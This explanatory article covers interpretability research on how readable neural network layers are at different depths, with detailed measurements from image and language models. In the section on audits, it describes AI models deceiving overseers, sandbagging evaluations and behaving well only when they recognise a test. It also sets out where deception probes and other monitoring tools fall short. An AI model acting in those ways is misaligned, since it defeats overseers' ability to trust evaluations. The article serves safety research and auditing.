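# Interpretability and network depth: reading abstract concepts such as deception inside AI models

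## Layers, activations and the two claims about depth

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and the people who train them usually cannot say how they reach a particular answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for the field, under which understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to use that knowledge in some other way, such as to control it.

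A network processes its input in successive layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Many researchers hold that the early layers, close to the input, are easier to understand than the late ones. This is a worry for AI safety because abstract properties such as deception, goals or the recognition of a test may take shape in the late layers, where the tools for finding them would be weakest. Whether this worry is justified depends on what a layer does, what a researcher looks for in it, and what "easier" means.

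### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "A report about the Impressionists" to show what a model's inner workings have to explain. A good model continues the phrase with "has", not "have".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, the vector for "Impressionists" reflects that word alone. Each layer then changes every vector in two steps.

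The first step is the attention block, which moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The model predicts the next word from the last position, but the subject of the sentence, "report", is several tokens back. At some point, attention has to carry the fact that the subject is singular to the last position.

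The second step is the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It computes a large number of weighted sums of the vector and passes each one through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the activations of the block's neurons. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block adds up these vectors, each scaled by how active its neuron is. With x for the vector that enters a layer and x′ for the one that leaves it, the whole layer comes to:

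h = x + attention(x)
x′ = h + MLP(h)

The plus signs mean that each block adds its result to what was there before. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer taking its input from the stream and adding its output to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "has" gets a higher probability than "have".

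A network's activations at a given layer are the numbers it computes there for a given input. Models have different numbers of layers (GPT-3 has 96, and many small research models have a dozen), so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. Layer 48 of GPT-3 is at 50%. These figures can be a little misleading because the residual stream is a running sum. A property that a tool detects in the stream at 80% may have been added at 30% and remained there, so the layer where something is readable may not be the layer that computed it.

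The field got its first picture of depth from image networks. The older ones have no residual stream, so each layer computes a new set of values from the layer before. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) surveys the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of one such image classifier. The first layer mostly detects edges and colour contrasts. By the third there are detectors for lines and tiny curves, by the fourth for small circles and triangles, and by the fifth for the boundaries of objects and crude heads. An image classifier continues to compute increasingly abstract features until it names the object, whereas a language model has to end with something more concrete, the next token.

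### What researchers look for in a layer

The obvious thing to study is a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel. Some units are easy to interpret, such as the InceptionV1 neurons that detect curves, but many are not. One neuron in the same network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

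For this reason most recent work looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that is taken to represent one property of the input or of the coming output. The textbook example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction. A direction can involve many units, and a space can hold far more directions than it has units if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Storing more features than there are units is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but when each was rare it stored more than two, with some interference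 between them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for undoing this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a short sum over a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues used this method to break the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features, most of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. But the reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.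 The dictionary may also lack the feature an investigator wants. For example, SAEs trained on general text tend to have no good feature for refusing a harmful request, although SAEs trained on chats have one.

A person or a language model can write a description of a unit or feature. An explanation score measures how well that description predicts when the unit or feature is active, or what it does. Activation-to-text models are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, or answer questions about them, without using a dictionary of features.

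To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations. For sentiment, the researcher would run positive and negative sentences through the model, fit the weights on some of them and test on the rest. Researchers usually score such a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random example with the property above a random example without it. A deception probe with an AUC of 0.9 would score a random deceptive answer above a random honest one nine times in ten. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

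Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe how subtracting enough of the sentiment direction makes a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

### The two claims

The claim that features become harder to characterise with depth began with work on vision models. Olah and colleagues chose the early layers of InceptionV1 partly because they are "particularly easy to study", since they lie close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they don't have many different neurons. By the fifth layer, they were already finding units that no longer fit a simple visual description but were not yet specific to any object. The best-known statement of the claim for language models is a guess. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes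 using one model to explain another's neurons, and reports that this works poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, states without hedging that explanation scores are low and get lower with depth.

More recently, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) described SAE features in a structured language and found that features in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B needed longer and more abstract descriptions. This is evidence that later features are more complex, but weaker evidence that they are harder to interpret, since a long description can still be accurate.

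Other measurements show no steady trend with depth. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that a layer's position in an image network is a poor predictor of how well people can interpret its units. *FADE* (2025) scored descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and found layer 12 the hardest to interpret and layer 20 the best on most measures. Elhage and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the residual stream's activations to be unusually hard to interpret in the middle of a model. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers before that point therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream connects them to just as many neurons in the layers after it.

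The second claim, which builds on the first, is that deception, goals and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so) lie in the layers where characterisation is weakest. The reasoning is that these properties are abstract and abstraction grows with depth, so they must sit in the late layers. This requires both that characterisation gets worse with depth and that these properties sit late, and the second condition is doubtful for language models. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a 2022 paper's rough account of transformers, in which the early layers assemble tokens into fairly concrete concepts, the middle layers handle more abstract ones, and the late layers turn concepts back into tokens. If so, abstract concepts should be easiest to find around the middle, and a tool that did badly in the last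 few layers might miss very few of them.

### Why an auditor wants to look inside

Reading deception from a model's activations matters because questioning the model can't reliably reveal it. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has hidden objectives or other unwanted tendencies. Its simplest methods are "black-box", meaning that auditors give the model questions and tasks and judge its responses. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviours that such tests can miss, including deceiving users, deliberately underperforming on evaluations and making use of situational awareness. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that without reliable deception detection nobody can trust an evaluation to reflect a model's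 true dispositions.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built probes to read activations because, as they explain in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a model's outputs may look harmless while its internal reasoning is misaligned. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls the argument for this approach simple and compelling. A sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda used to think this made interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he no longer does. Superposition and the errors of current tools make models hard to interpret even when they are not trying to hide anything, and finding no sign of deception does not come close to showing that there is none. He would keep interpretability as one imperfect source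 of evidence among several, which seems about right.

In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic points out that even a perfect lie detector would score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An auditor therefore has reason to look for the model's goals and its awareness of being evaluated, as well as for lies. Researchers often test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, because they can then check their results against a flaw they already know about.

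### Three meanings of "harder"

People who say late layers are harder to understand may have different tasks in mind, and a layer that is bad for one task can be fine for another.

Features in deeper layers may be harder to describe in words. A researcher starts from a unit or feature and tries to say what it stands for, and fails when no reasonable phrase fits. The description can cover what activates the feature or what the feature then does to the output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports scores for both in Gemma-2-9B. Between 70% and 90% depth, the score for triggers held steady above 80%, while the score for effects kept falling and reached its lowest point at 90%. Whether that model's last layers count as hard to describe therefore depends on which score is used.

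A concept may be harder to detect with a trained classifier, or probe, at later layers. A probe can do well even if nobody can describe what any single neuron in the layer does, because it sums over all of them. But it needs labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field currently lacks cases that one can confidently call deceptive or honest. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* identifies a more basic difficulty: "deception" describes a system by its intentions, an account of mechanisms describes it as an algorithm, and how the two relate is an open question. Neither problem has anything to do with depth, so a deception probe that fails at a late layer may be failing because of its labels.

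Finally, a feature may be harder to trace causally, which means finding what produced it and what it leads to. This takes intervention. For example, a researcher can run a model on "the capital of France is", swap in some activations from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A later feature has more layers of causes to trace but fewer layers of effects.

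A probe can detect a property in activations that have no influence on the output, so successful detection does not show that those activations cause the model's behaviour. This is a problem for deception, because a direction that tracks the concept might be active both when a model is deceiving its user and when it is summarising a novel about a swindler. Sharkey and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to distinguish recognising deception from causing it, but think that a method that flags both would still help an auditor catch actual deception, with some false alarms.

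## Image networks: how understandable are units from the first layer to the last?

The belief that early layers are the understandable ones comes largely from work on one network, InceptionV1. In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI set out to reverse engineer it neuron by neuron in a series of articles called the Circuits thread. To identify the 1,056 neurons in their survey of the first five layers, they looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, a synthetic image optimised to activate it (a feature visualisation), and its connections to neighbouring layers. They studied some curve detectors at article length but spent only a few minutes on each of many other neurons.

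They said much less about the later layers. In a conference talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If "early vision" means the 1,056 catalogued neurons, the team understood about 850 of those and about 2,150 of the roughly 9,000 later neurons, or about a quarter of the later ones.

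The fall from 80% to a quarter partly reflects where the team started, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that depth makes neurons harder to understand. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can read them without studying other neurons first. A weight in a later layer means little until the researcher knows what the neuron at its other end detects. A team that works forward from the input will therefore reach the last layers last, however hard they are to understand. *Zoom In* (2020), the introductory essay of the series, says the group had "only scratched the surface" of understanding one vision model.

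The Circuits team had good evidence about the units it studied closely. Olah describes how the team set the weights of hundreds of neurons by hand, across five layers, to build curve detectors that it could compare with the learned ones. Some neurons beyond the early layers were also clear. One responds to photographs of dogs, but the photographs alone don't show whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur. Feature visualisation showed that it detects heads, because the image had a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a dog's head. The Circuits work therefore shows that people can understand early units in unusual detail, but it doesn't compare them with late units on equal terms.

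### Matching units to a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already made that comparison, scoring every convolutional layer of a network by the same procedure. A unit in a convolutional layer is a channel, meaning one filter that passes over the whole image and maps how strongly its pattern appears at each place. The researchers compared these maps with images in which people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

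For each unit, they first found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged its map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above that level. Then they measured how well the marked area coincided with each labelled concept over the whole collection:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) ÷ (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if its IoU (intersection over union) for that concept exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they kept the best match. This threshold is low, since an overlap of about 8% of each area is enough when the marked and labelled areas are equally large. The best units scored far higher, such as a train detector in a 152-layer network with an IoU of 0.29. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. A layer's score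 is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

They applied this to two versions of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors of objects and their parts emerged in the fifth. This change in what units detect doesn't establish whether people understand the late ones less well. For the scene network, the researchers also showed each human rater 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them.

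| AlexNet trained on scenes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a human-written description that raters accepted | 57 of 96 (59%) | 126 of 256 (49%) | 247 of 384 (64%) | 258 of 384 (67%) | 194 of 256 (76%) |
| Of these, description also accepted by a second group | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Of these, automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

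By this measure, the fifth layer was the easiest to describe and the second was the hardest, which is nearly the reverse of the usual belief. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of lower layers. An edge detector is mathematically simple, but it is much easier to say what a set of image patches has in common when they all show a horse than when they share a mid-level texture.

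The automatic labels are less reliable evidence about depth because they depend on the list, which has hundreds of objects but only 11 colours and 47 textures. A unit that detects something missing from the list gets no credit. The Circuits team found this problem in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, where many units that looked like curve or boundary detectors matched an object best. One whose best match was "cat" appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. The method therefore tends to underrate early layers. The first two rows of the table avoid this problem because people wrote the descriptions, but they come from one small network.

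Bau and colleagues also checked whether single units were worth testing. They randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes the units together without losing information, and found 80% fewer distinct detectors. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with individual units, so scoring each unit measures something that random directions in the same space lack.

### Asking people to predict a unit

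The two-choice test requires no list of concepts. Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced it to measure whether people can predict a unit's response to new images after seeing examples of its behaviour. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new images, one from each extreme, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one they expect to activate the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

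*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the test to 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to much larger and newer models. Late layers usually have more units, so the researchers picked a layer at random, then a unit from it. They left out the very first convolutional layers, whose filters can be inspected directly. More than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave 133,310 answers, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as the examples, average scores were around 80% for every network, and none of the newer ones scored higher than GoogLeNet.

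The researchers then averaged the scores within each layer and correlated these averages with the layer's relative depth. Most of the networks showed no substantial correlation. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, which had learned to match images with captions from a collection of 400 million pairs. In both, later layers scored better, and the correlation was strong and highly significant. Networks of the same two designs showed much smaller correlations when trained on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The researchers tentatively suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

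The lack of a correlation in the other networks is limited evidence that depth makes no difference, because the sample was about 84 units per network. In a network with dozens of layers, that is only a few units per layer, so noise could easily hide a moderate trend. A steep decline with depth would have been harder to miss, and none of the nine networks is reported to have one.

All of these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new images is among the most activating in the whole dataset and the other is among the least. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, taking the strongly activating image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th and the 85th. They didn't change the examples. Accuracy fell drastically even at the 99th percentile, and it was close to chance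 there when the examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs.

The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This counts against the objection that the harder task is unfair because a unit could respond to one thing at its peak and to something else at moderate levels. A unit's score on the easy task was also a poor predictor of how far its score would fall on the harder ones. A person who can name a unit from the images that activate it most strongly may therefore know very little about how it responds to other images. This applies to both early and late units, and it limits what any of these scores can establish about depth.

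### Scoring 70 million units without people

Human testing was too expensive to cover whole networks. Testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units alone would have taken more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a formula, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

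It imitates someone who solves the task by comparing pictures. Call the strongly activating examples E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and call the two new images q⁺ and q⁻. A similarity function f compares two images. The researchers used DreamSim, which represents each image by features from several vision models, tuned to agree with human judgements of similarity, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two representations. The similarity of a new image q to a set of examples E is the average over its nine members:

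s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over all e in E

Next, the formula measures how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The answer is right if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋. To get a probability p of answering correctly, the researchers put the difference through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows:

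p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The score is the average of p over N = 20 tasks with different images for the same unit:

MIS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀) / 20

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. The constant α sets how much confidence a given difference produces. The researchers fitted it on 5% of the units with human scores and report α = 0.16. The paper seems to misstate the formula, which multiplies the difference by α. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never bring p above about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores up to 0.99. The software probably divides by 0.16 instead, which gives values in the right range (0.87 in this example).

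Across the human-tested units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 possible given the noise in the human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested its predictions on new units. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the two-choice test on them with 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

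They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, omitting the first and last layer of each. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91 across networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is popular among interpretability researchers, so they may have overestimated how readable image networks are.

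To see how scores changed with depth, they grouped layers by type and averaged the scores in 30 bins from the start of the network to the end. The scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, climbed steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. The correlation between depth and score was strongly positive for convolutional and linear layers (0.85) and for two common kinds of normalisation layer, which rescale activations (0.77 and 0.85), but zero for a third kind of normalisation layer.

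This is the best available evidence on depth in image networks. The high scores in the earliest layers fit the Circuits team's experience, and the drop in the last tenth of the network fits the worry about late layers. Between about 20% and 90% of the way through, however, deeper layers are easier to interpret. The differences are modest, with nearly all the bin averages between about 0.78 and 0.90. Scores vary much more between individual units in a network than between layer averages, and in the networks with the widest spread, a separate group of units scores barely above guessing.

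Layer width could explain some of the rise in scores. Wider layers scored higher, with a clear correlation for convolutional and linear layers and a weak one for batch normalisation. The idea of superposition predicts this, because fewer features have to share units when a layer has more of them. But the researchers had only five bins of width, and they warn that the correlation may reflect something else, such as depth. Bau and colleagues had kept depth fixed and widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, with some other changes to the end of the network, and found many more distinct concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. This supports a role for width, although a layer with three times as many units also has more chances to match a concept on the list.

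Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through its training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Most of the jump came from later layers, while early layers hardly changed at first. The researchers suspect that the network quickly learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to read. If so, the same late layer can be easy to interpret at one stage of training and harder at another.

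### What the two-choice test lets through

The human scores and the MIS rely on the same task, which participants can solve without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that a participant can answer correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the new images, the other image must be the answer.

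They tested how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about the unit, so participants should have had to guess, but they got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). Older scores are therefore too high, by an amount that varies between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher, at about 27 points above its baseline against 23 for ResNet-50.

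The MIS has the same shortcut built into it, as one can see by rearranging its terms:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket compares the new images only with the weak examples. It can push the score well above 0.5 even when the strong examples are uninformative and the first bracket is zero.

We can't tell from this experiment how much the flaw distorts the depth curve, because Colin and colleagues report one baseline per network rather than one per layer. If the shortcut works equally well at every depth, it changes the curve's height but not its shape. But late units respond to whole objects, and the images they respond to least may also form recognisable groups, like the corn. In that case, part of the rise through the middle of the network would come from the wrong image being easier to rule out. The table of AlexNet layers doesn't have this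 problem, because its raters judged descriptions and had no second image to rule out.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants cannot answer by ruling out a wrong image. In both, participants see a synthetic visualisation of a feature, nine images that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each image. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image (localizability) or describe the feature in their own words (semanticity).

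To score a click, the researchers rank the feature's activity at that point among all points in the image. They then rescale the ranking so that a point with average activity scores 0.5 and the most active point scores 1. For example, if the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 91st scores 0.85 because it is 70% of the way from the average to the top. This keeps scores comparable between features that cover half an image and features confined to a small spot. For written descriptions, one score uses a model that compares text with pictures to measure how well the text fits the active parts of the example images. Another measures how closely different participants' descriptions agree.

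They used these tasks on six vision transformers, which take patches of an image in place of words. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data to serve many purposes. They tested SAE features instead of single units, choosing features by how much each contributed to the model's classification of a fixed set of 559 images, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no systematic difference between SAE features and units on the MIS, but that was with the flawed task.

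| Model | Training | Localizability (%) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Participants felt surest about DINOv2, which did worst on both measures shown here, so a feature that seems obvious to the person describing it may still be misunderstood. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features were. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions did better than those whose features spread over the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for localizability,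 though over only six models. Accuracy on standard vision tasks was not significantly related to any of the scores, but with six models only a very strong relation would have been significant.

CLIP's position below ViT-B is consistent with the earlier finding that CLIP's later layers are its most interpretable, because that finding compared them only with CLIP's own early layers. The ranking here compares CLIP's final features with ViT-B's.

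Colin and colleagues examined only the last internal representation of each model, so their study doesn't show how understandability changes with depth and can't confirm or refute the curve from the 835 networks. Testing that curve with their method would require running the clicking and describing tasks on earlier layers of the same models.

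## Language models: explanation scores from layer to layer

Human testing was too expensive to cover even one whole image network, and language models have far more neurons. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 in its MLP blocks. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a description and a score for each one, both generated by a newer model, GPT-4. Many of the explanation scores now in use derive from this work, as does much of the belief that the late layers of language models are hard to explain.

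### Explain, simulate, score

GPT-4 first reads text excerpts that strongly activate a given neuron, with the activation shown for each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week". It then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation at each token of some test excerpts, using only the explanation and the text. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

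Suppose a test excerpt consists of the tokens "Closed", "on", "Sunday", "and", "holidays":

True activations: 0, 0, 8, 0, 2
Predicted activations: 0, 0, 7, 1, 0

The true values have a mean of 2 and the predicted ones a mean of 1.6. Subtracting the means leaves the deviations −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 and −1.6, −1.6, 5.4, −0.6, −1.6. The correlation is the sum of their products, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

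r = 40 ÷ √(48 × 37.2) ≈ 0.95

This is a very high score for an explanation that missed "holidays" completely. Predicting 8 for "Sunday" and 0 for everything else would score even higher, at 0.97, but an explanation that got "holidays" exactly right and missed "Sunday" would score 0. The correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, so an explanation can score well while missing most of the weaker ones.

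Explanation scores also depend on the choice of excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may trigger almost no activity to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most. According to Bau Lab's course notes, these scores were more encouraging than scores on random text alone.

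Bills and colleagues had a stricter test as well, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 was running, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from the originals:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) ÷ (shift with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the model's output is the same with the predictions as with the real neuron, and a score of 0 means the predictions do no better than a constant. This scoring method took too much compute to run on everything, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

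OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored badly. It found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, a fraction of one percent of the total, and most of these were "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those that people wrote, so some of the low scores must be due to GPT-4 and not the neurons.

Bau Lab's notes report that scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. They give an average for only one layer, layer 10, where neurons scored 0.147 on top-and-random excerpts. The team also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Because the search optimised the score,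 it will have favoured directions that are easy to describe. Even so, these directions scored about five times the neuron average, so a curve of neuron scores shows little about what else is in a layer.

OpenAI offered its guess about later layers to explain why scores dropped sharply in larger models, and the fall in scores with depth inside a model gives it some support. But larger models are also wider and better trained, and their neurons may simply behave in more complicated ways at every depth.

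Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues also found that explanation scores fell in later layers, in their case for dictionary features rather than neurons. They studied BERT, an older language model, using features from a precursor of today's SAEs. A language model described each feature, then wrote new text to fit the description. The score was the number of standard deviations by which this text raised the feature's activation compared with unrelated text.

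### Input scores and output scores

All of the scores so far, except the ablation score, are input scores, which measure how well a description predicts which text activates a feature. An output score measures how well a description predicts how the feature changes the text the model writes next. To get one, a researcher has to strengthen, weaken or replace the feature and look at the effect.

The two scores can differ widely for the same feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get a perfect input score in both cases, but a reader could not tell from it which effect the neuron has.

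*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, an SAE feature in layer 32 of the 42-layer model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, but those contexts share no simple property that a reader could point to. Predicting where the feature activates would mean redoing much of the computation that the model does before layer 32. The best description based on the feature's inputs was only 60% accurate at separating excerpts that activate it from those that don't, compared with 50% for guessing.

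For features like this one, Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score. They let the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A second language model then reads a continuation and assigns a probability to the description of the feature:

S = average log-probability of the description after text written with the intervention − the same after normal text

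If strengthening the feature fills the text with talk of reputation, the description "words about reputation" becomes much easier to guess, and S is large. A strong enough intervention can make any feature look interpretable, because the model starts repeating the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only under interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities.

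In layer 32, features with low input scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, though the relation was weak. Some features that look uninterpretable on an ordinary explanation score are therefore easy to explain by their effects. A layer with many such features will get a low average input score, so a depth curve drawn from input scores alone will make the layer look hard to understand.

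The measurements do not neatly fit the pattern one might expect, in which input scores fall with depth and output scores rise. One might expect this because a later feature has more layers of causes behind it and fewer layers of effects ahead.

### Scores by layer since 2023

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to describe SAE features in two smaller models, giving it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. To score the descriptions, they replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions, which are at least five times cheaper to run. In "detection", a language model uses the description to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the language model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings slightly better than simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared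 with 0.60.

These scores were lowest in the first few layers and stayed level after that. Among a few features that Paulo and colleagues picked at random, one in layer 0 was described as "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", followed by several qualifications, and scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. One in layer 5, for feminine pronouns and other signs of a female presence, scored 0.95 and 0.88. But another in layer 40, for verbs of necessity, ability and preparedness, scored only 0.63 and 0.59, so late layers can have badly described features even when the average score stays level.

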